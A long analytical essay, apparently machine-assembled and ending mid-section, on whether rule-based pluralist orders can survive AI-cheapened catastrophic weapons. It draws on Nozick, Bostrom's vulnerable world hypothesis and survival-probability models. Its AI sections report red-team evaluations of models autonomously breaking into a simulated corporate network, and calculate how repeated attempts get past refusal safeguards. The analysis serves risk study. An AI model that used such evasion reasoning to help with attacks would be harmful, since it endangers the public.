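# Can Rule-Based Pluralist Orders Survive Cheap AI-Enabled Catastrophic Weapons?

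## Communities under common rules, and the problem of cheap catastrophic weapons

In a rule-based pluralist order, communities with different aims live under a few common rules. The rules forbid harm to others and set no goal that everyone must share. A monastery, a commune and a free-trading city could all belong to one, each running its own affairs as its members saw fit, provided that none attacked or poisoned its neighbors. A common authority, which may be a single body or a joint arrangement, enforces the rules between communities. Members keep a right of exit, so they may leave for another community or found a new one.

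Such an order assumes that a community that breaks the rules can do only limited harm, so the others will survive, punish it and carry on. Advances in AI put that assumption in doubt because they may let one community, or a few people inside it, build a weapon or an AI system that endangers everyone. The first serious breach of the rule against harm might then leave nobody to enforce it.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

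The best-known philosophical account of the order is the last chapter of Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a book defending a minimal state that does little more than enforce contracts and protect people against violence, theft and fraud. The chapter opens with a thought experiment in which each person can imagine a world to live in and fill it with inhabitants, but every inhabitant can do the same and may leave for a world of their own. If a would-be tyrant imagines a world of servants, they leave at once, since they would do better in a world that contained everyone except him. A world is stable only if no group of its members would gain by seceding together. Because people want different things, there will be many stable worlds and no single best one.

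The real-life counterpart is a wide range of communities that people may enter if the members accept them, leave when they wish, and reshape as they like. Nozick calls this arrangement the framework. He argues for it partly on the grounds that people differ too much for any one society to suit them all, and his examples include Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha and Frank Sinatra. He also argues that even if one kind of society were best for everybody, nobody could design it without experimenting, so people have to try many kinds, abandon the ones that fail and copy the ones that work.

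The communities need not be liberal. They may restrict which books circulate or what sexual behavior they allow, and a small communist community may refuse to let a member stay while opting out of equal sharing. Nozick expects "visionaries and crackpots, maniacs and saints" to try out their ideas. The only utopians who must oppose the framework are those he calls imperialistic, who would force everyone into one pattern. Bader's *The framework for utopia* points out that the framework allows diversity without requiring it, so if everyone came to want the same kind of community, one kind would be enough. Bader finds Nozick's arguments for the minimal state inadequate, though he grants that they establish interesting and important results.

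The framework rests on an idea from earlier in the book, the side-constraint: a limit on what anyone may do to others, whatever good would come of crossing it. Nozick contrasts this with the view that respect for rights is a goal to maximize. Suppose a mob is killing and burning its way through part of a town, and someone could calm it by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. If the goal is to minimize rights violations, he should punish the man, since one violation prevents many, but a side-constraint forbids it. Nozick's reason is that persons are separate. Society is not a super-person whose gain could make up for the man's loss, so punishing him would only harm him for the benefit of other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* finds this argument too easy, because a utilitarian need not believe in a super-person and can simply hold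 that it is rational to keep losses low, whoever bears them.

Nozick's most relevant passage on weapons that could kill a large part of humanity is a footnote in which he asks whether side-constraints are absolute or whether people may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". He writes that he hopes largely to avoid the question. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (2026), a critique in the *Journal of Libertarian Studies*, contends that his defense of the state already relies, without admitting it, on rights that are not absolute. If so, the theory has some room for emergency measures but no stated limit on them. Whether others may stop a community before it attacks also depends on Nozick's treatment of risk.

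Nozick only sketches the common authority. Its main job is to prevent some communities from invading and seizing others. It also settles disputes that the parties cannot resolve peacefully and enforces the right of exit. Nozick recognizes that enforcing this right quickly becomes difficult. A person who wants to leave may owe the community for an education, have a family to support, or have committed an offense the community wants to punish. Children may not know that other ways of life exist. Nozick refers readers to the standard literature on federations and checks and balances for ways to control an authority strong enough to do all this.

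Nozick also acknowledges that real communities differ from those in his thought experiment, where one community can affect another only by attracting its members away. Real communities "impinge upon one another", so they need foreign relations and means of self-defense. He treats this as one practical difficulty among several, alongside the cost of moving house, and that ranking is fair when weapons are ordinary.

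### The Archipelago

The blogger Scott Alexander gave the idea a more concrete form in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard reveals an unknown chain of islands and offers a free ship to any group of like-minded people large enough to start a colony. Conservatives found a community that bans sexual deviancy and unwholesome films. Followers of Ayn Rand found one with no business regulation at all, and some people who want to lose weight found one where nobody may leave an open box of donuts in the doctors' lounge. Over them all stands a united government, UniGov, with a short list of powers:

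- UniGov stops invasions. Every community contributes to a single military, whose only job is to defeat anyone who tries to invade another community.
- It stops harm that crosses borders. Alexander's example is carbon: if some communities' emissions threaten to destroy others through global warming, UniGov puts an end to them, by force if necessary.
- It blocks unwanted media. Each community decides how much information it will accept from outside, and no other community may broadcast more at it.
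- It guarantees exit. Anyone who wants to leave goes to a UniGov embassy and receives a free ticket out, and UniGov destroys any community that uses coercion to keep a member.

UniGov also collects taxes, some of them meant to discourage people from getting a costly education in one community and then moving to a cheaper one. It regulates child-rearing too, requiring every child to attend a class in which a UniGov representative describes the other communities and explains how to reach them. This intrudes on communities that may have moved to the islands to escape outside influence, but Alexander accepts it because the right to leave means little to children who don't know about other communities.

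Alexander gives UniGov no comparable power to look for weapons. Its military responds to attempted invasions, and its carbon rule deals with a harm that builds up visibly over decades. If a few people on one island were secretly culturing a pathogen, UniGov could forbid it, but nothing on Alexander's list would let it find out before the pathogen got out.

Alexander doubts that the scheme is practical. The world has no vast unsettled frontier, and people seldom use the exit rights they have. Americans who threaten to move to Canada, for example, rarely go, because property, friends, family and jobs keep them at home. He offers the Archipelago as a pure case to compare real societies against, and thinks it is worth moving somewhat in its direction.

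Writers on advanced AI have since revived the idea. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement, uses the word viatopia for a halfway stage from which society can still steer toward an excellent future, whatever that turns out to be. He wants many moral outlooks to be able to flourish at this stage. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, reads viatopia as a descendant of Nozick's framework, which he thinks has "arguably" become the closest thing to a consensus view of a good future among people who work on progress studies, AI alignment, rationalism and effective altruism. That is one writer's reading of a fairly small and like-minded circle, and it is little evidence of opinion elsewhere.

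Ramsahoye worries about cultural conquest, in which AI helps an aggressive ideology spread until it replaces all others. He concludes that the order can contain such an ideology only if defenses against it are reliably stronger than the means of spreading it. If attackers have the advantage, he writes, the other communities would have to exclude expansionist cultures or even eliminate them. His argument applies at least as strongly to pathogens and bombs, because a community can recover from a bad idea but may not survive a catastrophic weapon.

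### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examines what happens to a society when the means of destruction become cheap. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and Bostrom attributes this to luck. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

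Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Scientists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make, which is a large part of why only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could try to keep the discovery secret, but he would have to tell other physicists why they should keep quiet. The government could close every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would discover it independently. After a few cities had been destroyed, the authorities might confiscate glass and batteries, execute people on the spot for possessing them, and fill every neighborhood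 with paid informants. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb.

Bostrom generalizes from this to the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it has moved far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines civilizational devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He set the bar below extinction because he is asking when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures, and harm on that scale would seem to be enough.

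The semi-anarchic default condition, which is roughly the world as it is, has three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably detect and stop a destructive act by an individual or small group before it happens. Second, capacity for global governance is limited, so no dependable mechanism solves coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. Third, actors have diverse motivations. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

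A world in this condition can be vulnerable in four ways.

- In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. "Easy nukes" is the example.
- In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors able to devastate civilization have incentives to do so or to risk it. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whichever side fires first comes through fairly safely, and each has reason to fear that the other will.
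- In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each gain from some slightly damaging act, and the acts add up to devastation. Here the example is a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real one, so that warming reaches 15 or 20 degrees Celsius.
- In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk that makes accidental devastation the default result of discovering it. A physics experiment might, against all expectation, start a reaction that turns ordinary matter into "strange" matter and destroys the planet.

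In the Type-1 case, the harder a weapon is to make, the more destructive it must be for the world to count as vulnerable. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. If they produce one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive and the world might not count as vulnerable. If they produce a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years, because one success anywhere would be enough to end it.

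Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not mean that civilization is doomed, because a vulnerable world can still be made stable. He considers four ways to do this: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much stronger preventive policing and much stronger global governance. He expects only limited help from the first two and concludes that a general ability to cope with black balls would need both of the others. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of strong policing and global governance because he considers them well known, but those drawbacks are half of the problem for a pluralist order.

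### Where the order and the hypothesis collide

Two of the three features that make a vulnerable world deadly are things that a rule-based pluralist order protects on purpose.

Diverse motivation is the plainer case, because the order exists so that people can act on different ideas of the good life. Disagreeing about religion or property is very different from wanting to end civilization, and even a perfectly uniform society would have an apocalyptic residual of people who want to end it. But the order denies the common authority the means to shrink that residual. The authority may not mold people's values or break up a community because its beliefs are alarming, and it must let like-minded people gather and govern themselves. Alexander's scheme would have let Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that Bostrom cites because it sought both nuclear and biological weapons, found its own community.

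The design also limits policing. In both Nozick's version and Alexander's, the authority acts mainly at the borders between communities and doesn't interfere inside a community so long as its members can leave. Even if some communities choose to watch their members closely, someone could build a weapon that threatens everyone in a community that doesn't.

The order does better on global governance than the semi-anarchic default. A working UniGov could handle a Type-2b vulnerability, because that case calls for a power to stop carbon emissions. It might also restrain some Type-2a dangers if it were stronger than any single community. Its powers come into play too late against a Type-1 vulnerability.

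The order's usual safeguards fail there too. Leaving protects people from their own community but not from someone else's pathogen, which will reach their new home as easily as their old one. Trial and error, Nozick's method of discovering good societies, works only while failures stay local, because other communities must survive to learn from the one that failed.

Any proposed remedy therefore has to pass two tests. First, it must prevent civilizational devastation, including by people whom no threat of punishment would deter. Second, it must leave communities free to live by rules their neighbors dislike, members free to leave, and new communities free to form. The second test concerns this freedom, not how much variety results from it. If the hypothesis is true, the Archipelago as Alexander describes it passes the second test but fails the first. The police state in the optimistic version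 of "easy nukes" fails the second outright, and it may well fail the first too, since many cities are destroyed before it gains control.

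## How small risks add up across many communities

A pluralist order survives only if no community ever causes a catastrophe, so even small risks add up across communities and years. Each community can be very unlikely to cause one in any given year, and the order can still be unlikely to last a century.

### The survival formula

Suppose there are N communities, each with the same chance p of causing civilizational devastation in any one year, and suppose they act independently. A single community gets through a year without causing devastation with probability 1 − p. For all N communities to do so for T years, this has to happen N × T times in a row, so:

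chance of survival = (1 − p)^(NT) ≈ e^(−NpT) when p is small

With 1,000 communities and a p of 1 in 100,000, the yearly risk for the whole order is about 1 percent. Over a century, NpT equals 1, so the chance of survival is e^(−1), or 37 percent, and the chance of devastation is 63 percent. Keeping the century-long chance of devastation to 1 percent requires a p of about 1 in 10 million. The table gives the chance of devastation within a century for other combinations.

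| Communities | p = 1 in 100,000 | p = 1 in 1 million | p = 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 63% |

No community could tell from its own history which of these risk levels applied to it. Even at a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, it would have a 99 percent chance of going a thousand years without a catastrophe.

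If the yearly risk stays constant, however small, the chance of surviving forever is zero. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks 2008) shows that to do better, the yearly risk has to keep falling fast enough that the sum of all future yearly risks stays finite. If a 1 percent risk shrinks by a tenth every year, the total future risk equals ten years at the starting level, and civilization has about a 90 percent chance of lasting forever. If the risk shrinks by only a hundredth every year, the total equals a hundred years at the starting level, and the chance is 37 percent.

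A risk can also keep falling forever, but too slowly to prevent eventual devastation. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) gives the example of hazards of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, where the chance of surviving them all is infinitesimal. This matters less in practice. If the risk is 1 percent in the first year, 1/2 percent in the second, 1/3 percent in the third and so on, devastation is still certain eventually, but civilization has an 87 percent chance of lasting a million years.

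The yearly risk may not fall. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models economic growth under advanced AI, includes a scenario in which the risk of extinction rises with the logarithm of consumption. If consumption grows exponentially, the risk in that scenario rises only linearly, but extinction is still certain eventually. In a pluralist order, the total risk can also rise because people are free to found new communities. If the number of communities, N, grows, the yearly risk from each, p, has to fall faster than N rises for the total risk to decline.

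### From communities to individuals

Once a weapon is cheap enough for one person to build, the risk depends on how many people could build it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment would deter. At one in a million, a world of 8 billion people contains 8,000 of them. He bases this estimate not on a count but on the variety of human character, arguing that some fraction of people will choose any action, however self-defeating, out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) lists some likely members: fanatics who believe the world must perish to be saved, ecoterrorists who want to rid the biosphere of humans, people like school shooters who want to kill as many as they can before dying, and some negative utilitarians, who value preventing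 suffering above everything else.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organization GovAI, offers a rough check on Bostrom's figure. Righetti used past attempts to obtain unconventional weapons, assassination plots against US presidents and other comparisons to estimate that, among people able to make a dangerous virus, between 0.01 and 0.3 per million would try in any given year, depending on their training. Bostrom's figure is a share of the population, but it can be converted to a yearly rate. If everyone in a one-in-a-million residual made one attempt in fifty years of adult life, the rate would be 0.02 per million per year, near the bottom of Righetti's range. This agreement is only loose support, since Righetti's estimates could be off by about a factor of ten in either direction.

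People with the motive to attack also need the means. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could make such a virus, and that 981,000 could if AI systems were able to coach them through the laboratory work and planning. With no new safeguards, that increase would raise the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent. If those rates held for a century, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be 14 percent without AI coaching and 63 percent with it. Righetti expects such an epidemic to kill about 2.5 million people on average, about 0.2 percent of the 1.2 billion deaths that would meet Bostrom's threshold.

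### Why changing people's minds helps so little

One response is to reduce the number of would-be destroyers by drawing people out of extremism. Bostrom expects that halving that number would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many destroyers it would take to devastate civilization. He considers it roughly equally likely that a future weapon would let one person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of destroyers needed could therefore be anywhere from one to many thousands, with each tenfold range about equally likely.

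Halving the residual from 8,000 to 4,000 makes a difference only if the number needed lies between those two figures. Otherwise, both are enough or neither is. A factor of two is about 0.3 of a tenfold step, since log10(2) ≈ 0.3. If the uncertainty is spread evenly over five tenfold steps, the chance that the number falls in the gap is 0.3 divided by 5, or about 6 percent. Bostrom's range of 5 to 10 percent corresponds to uncertainty spanning six steps at the low end and three at the high end.

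In the survival formula, halving N or p halves the yearly risk, but when the expected number of devastations is large, this hardly changes the chance of at least one. Reducing the expected number from eight to four lowers that chance only from 99.97 to 98 percent. Halving the yearly risk does double the average wait for the first devastation, which could matter a great deal if a defense is on the way.

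Bostrom thinks changing preferences is more promising when few actors are able to cause the harm. A new weapon might at first be usable only by specialists in one type of laboratory, and screening job applicants there could delay misuse by a few years. In a Type-2a vulnerability, the actors may be a handful of states, and the danger would shrink if their relations were as friendly as those between Finland and Sweden. He is less hopeful about Type-2b, where a small private gain, perhaps under 1 percent of income, might tempt half the world into a harmful act. Making people altruistic enough to refuse gains below 2 percent would help only in cases where the gain was between 1 and 2 percent.

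Ćirković objects in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the residual has no fixed size, because he thinks totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of it. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. If he is right, heavier surveillance could create some of the people it is meant to catch. He relies on the novel and on scholarship about totalitarian ideology and has no data on actual attackers, so the size of the effect is unknown. If it is large, a police state would fail to prevent devastation partly because it doesn't leave communities free.

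### Sotos's model of a civilization's lifetime

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same survival formula to ask why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations. Sotos, a physician, defines E as the number of entities able to end civilization and P as the yearly chance that a given one does so, whether from hate, folly, mental illness or ineptitude. Assuming the first use is always fatal, a civilization's median lifetime is about 0.7/(E × P) years, and the mean is below 1/(E × P).

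For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts E at about 2, the leaders of the United States and Russia, because few others could build and deliver enough bombs. He thinks biotechnology could raise E enormously. To estimate how far, he searched PubMed, a medical research database, for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015 and found about 1.56 million different author names, about 180,000 of them on five or more papers. Sotos grants that far fewer people engineer organisms, but he thinks a few innovations could quickly raise E to 10,000.

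If 10,000 entities each have a P of 1 in 10 million, the median lifetime is about 700 years, but the cumulative risk reaches 1 percent within ten years. A million entities with a P of 1 in a billion give the same result, because the risk depends on the product of E and P. Sotos imagines a million people engineering viruses for cancer patients in the world's hospitals, and doubts that human nature allows a P as low as 1 in a billion. If E grows by 2 percent a year, the median lifetime falls from 700 years to about 135.

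Sotos concludes that humanity's median survival time is decades to centuries, but this depends almost entirely on P, which he assumes. With E at 180,000, a P of 1 in 10 million gives a median of 39 years, while a P of 1 in a billion gives 3,900. He also counts authors as people who might be able to exploit a technique that nobody has yet described. The model is more useful for showing how low P would have to be for civilization to last than for predicting how long it will last.

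### Devastation that nobody wants

Accidents contribute to p even if every community is peaceful. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo test bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would not contribute to the reaction. Manhattan Project scientists had earlier calculated, correctly, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom considers it lucky that the error was in the Castle Bravo calculation rather than the earlier one.

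Good intentions don't remove the danger either. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of agents who care only about the common good. Each can carry out a project alone, and does so if it estimates that the project's value is positive. These estimates contain random errors, so a harmful project goes ahead if just one agent overestimates its value enough to think it beneficial.

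If each of N agents has a chance p of misjudging a harmful project and going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is one minus the survival formula for a single round. In an example from the paper, the project's true value is −1 and the agents' errors in estimating it have a standard deviation of 1. The chance that the project goes ahead is 16 percent with one agent, about 50 percent with four, and 82 percent with ten. Thomas Austin's release of European rabbits in Australia in 1859 is a historical example. Many other people could have released them, and Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits "could do little harm".

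Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents in this position hold a majority vote, defer to existing laws and customs, or demand a much higher estimated value before acting alone. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar could agree on guidelines. Each remedy would require a community to give up a decision that a pluralist order would normally leave to it.

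The paper concedes that history may not support its advice, since dissidents acting alone have brought about much progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies to the paper on those grounds. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues instead that agents who learn from the fact that nobody else has acted will make fewer mistakes. Both are good reasons to leave most decisions with communities, but they are weaker where a project could devastate civilization, because history contains only mistakes that civilization survived.

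Rivalry can make a known risk seem worth taking. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question. Their leaders might still have tested the bomb, for fear that Hitler would get one first. Bostrom classes this as a Type-2a vulnerability, like the temptation to strike first in a war. Such a race could raise p for every community in it at once.

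### How far to trust the formula

The formula assumes that communities act independently, but they don't. If in any year either all 1,000 communities attacked or none did, the yearly risk would be p rather than 1,000 times p. For a given average p, clustering therefore makes a year with at least one attack less likely. But whatever causes the clustering may also raise the average. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and that some studies find that news reports of shootings prompt imitation. Clustering is also more dangerous when it takes hundreds of attacks to devastate civilization, as with "easy nukes", because survivors have less time to respond between attacks.

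Independence can also reduce risk, as Eubanks illustrates with hard drives. Suppose someone adds one more copy of a file every year and replaces any drive that fails. If each drive has a 50 percent chance of lasting the year and the drives fail independently, the file has a 29 percent chance of lasting forever. Many separate communities protect civilization from local disasters in the same way. But any constant risk of losing every copy at once reduces the chance of lasting forever to zero, and a weapon that reaches every community creates such a risk.

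Nobody knows p, and this uncertainty somewhat improves the odds of survival. Suppose p is equally likely to be 1 in a million or 19 in a million for every community. The average is still 1 in 100,000, but the chance of devastation within a century is 47 percent instead of 63. Variation in P between actors instead lowers the chance of survival, as Sotos remarks, because one person certain to attack outweighs any number of harmless ones. The effect of uncertainty also depends on whether every threat shares the same unknown chance. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) considers N separate threats and treats every possible chance of surviving each one as equally likely. The chance of surviving them all is then 2^(−N), or about 1 in 1,000 for ten threats. If one unknown chance applied to all ten, the chance of surviving them all would be 1 in 11.

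Survival is evidence about p. In the example with two possible values, a century without devastation would raise the probability of the lower value from 50 to 86 percent. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives a reason not to rely on this evidence too early. Dangerous weapons usually come from people who understand something new and search deliberately, so the fact that none has turned up by chance is weak evidence that none exists. Survival before a weapon becomes cheap is also weak evidence about the risk afterward. Near misses might make communities more careful, an effect Sotos leaves out, but they might also prompt other people to try the same thing.

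The best evidence for a low p is that so few people have tried to cause mass death with biological weapons. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) extrapolates from past attacks, assuming one attack a year and a fixed ratio between the frequencies of small and large ones. On those assumptions, an attack that killed 15 percent of humanity would happen about once every 35,000 years, a risk of 0.3 percent per century. The paper calls this extrapolation naive. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity mostly to the limits of technology and holds that many people would be motivated if the means were widely available. Public records may also miss many attempts. Righetti found about 8 public cases involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, but some experts told him that more than 10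 people a year intend to use it.

*Who Should We Fear More* models a biological attack as a chain of steps, each of which powerful actors are more likely to complete than weak ones. When there are many steps, the most likely culprit is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. This suggests that the reassuring record so far, which comes from a world with many steps, could stop being a guide if that number falls.

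### What merging communities would change

If communities merged in pairs, N would fall by half, and the formula would appear to promise half the risk. It does so only if a merged community is no more dangerous than each of its parts was, and that depends on where the danger comes from. The yearly risk has two parts:

yearly risk ≈ N × d + M × q

Here d is the yearly chance that a community causes devastation through its collective decisions, M is the number of individuals able to cause it on their own, and q is the yearly chance that a given one of them does. Merging communities lowers their number, N, but doesn't change M or q, because a world state of 8 billion people would contain the same 8,000 members of the residual. Suppose collective decisions and individuals each contribute half of a 1 percent yearly risk. Merging 1,000 communities into ten, with d unchanged, would cut the chance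 of devastation within a century from 63 to 40 percent, and merging those ten into one would lower it very little further.

Even the first part of the risk depends on the number of independent decisions, and communities can reduce that number without merging. Suppose five people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly approving a disastrous project. If any one of them can start it, the chance that it goes ahead is about 1 in 200. If three of the five must agree, and they judge independently, the chance is about 1 in 100 million. Communities could vote jointly on such projects and stay as different as they liked in everything else.

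A vote does not reduce the second part, because people who want to destroy civilization will act without permission. That part shrinks only if fewer people have the means, fewer have the motive, or the chance of stopping them improves.

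## How far AI has lowered the cost of catastrophic attack

The number of people able to cause a catastrophe depends on how much money, skill and time an attack takes. AI has reduced some of these requirements sharply and others very little. The difference is clearest when an attack is divided into four stages: designing the weapon, producing it, delivering it, and concealing the work.

### Four stages of an attack

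AI helps most with design, which is largely reading, calculating and planning. A chatbot can explain technical literature to a beginner and suggest why an experiment failed. But its advice may be wrong, and a beginner often can't tell.

How much AI can help produce a weapon depends on the weapon. An AI that writes code can produce malicious software outright, because the finished code is the weapon. Making a pathogen takes equipment, materials and hands-on skill. A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which advice can't supply.

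Cyberattacks take little effort to deliver, since AI agents can attack many networks at once. A contagious pathogen spreads without further effort, but the maker of a new pathogen can't know beforehand how it will behave in people. Weapons that don't spread have to reach each target separately, and AI helps only with planning the delivery.

AI makes a planned attack easier to conceal by reducing the number of people who need to know about it. A group that once had to recruit specialists, any of whom might go to the police, can put its questions to a model instead. But commercial AI services keep records of what their customers ask, and suppliers keep records of what they sell. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on private hardware avoids only the AI service's records.

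An attack fails if any stage fails, so making one stage easier can raise the chance of success only to a limit. Suppose an attack has four stages, and the attacker has an independent 20 percent chance of getting through each. The attack then succeeds 0.16 percent of the time. If AI made the design stage certain to succeed, that would rise to 0.8 percent, and if it made production certain too, to 4 percent. A computer can carry out every stage of a cyberattack, which is one reason AI has made faster progress there than in biology.

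### Breaking into computer networks

The best figures on cost come from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading AI models. Zero Energy is the institute's simulation of the network of an imaginary company doing sensitive commercial research. Staff had left a weak route for the models to find in earlier simulations, but this time they left none and followed many standard defensive practices. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the simulation took five months to build and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

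OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The median cost of the same break-in fell by about 60 percent between the two models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Both Astra models also formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its simulations before.

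Some of the conditions favored the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, and the network had automated controls but no security team watching it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a setup error that gave the models more internal access than intended, so they started like an attacker with a foothold, though without login credentials. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but less to search. The result therefore does not show whether either model could avoid detection, keep its access or do lasting damage on a live network. The institute still regards its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because it expects the models can do more than it saw.

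*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, covers real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite, so some targets are evidently still beyond GPT-6 Astra's ability, even though it beat Zero Energy every time.

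The rapid gains of 2026 first drew wide attention in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Some skeptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, weighs the public evidence on two skills.

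The first skill is exploiting a known flaw. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure this skill, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The second skill is finding flaws, where the gain is unclear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organizations were 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so the extra spending may explain much of the rise. In curl, a code library that people had already checked heavily with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

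Criminals have been slower to benefit than the tests might suggest. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September 2026 that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, however, the National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked, so AI has so far mostly made ordinary attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

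OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, the top tier of its risk framework, and the institute's results support that rating. One criterion for the tier is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and keeps a more permissive version for approved security users.

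Safeguards make it harder to use AI for an attack, but a high refusal rate is not enough on its own to stop people who keep trying. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59 percent. The true figure could be much lower, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI monitors accounts that look risky.

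### Laboratory trials with novices

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so they give them harmless tasks that require similar skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest such trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet.

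Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, against five (6.6 percent) in the internet group, a difference well within chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95 percent range, 0.74 to 2.62). That range is consistent with no benefit, but makes a tenfold benefit from those models very unlikely.

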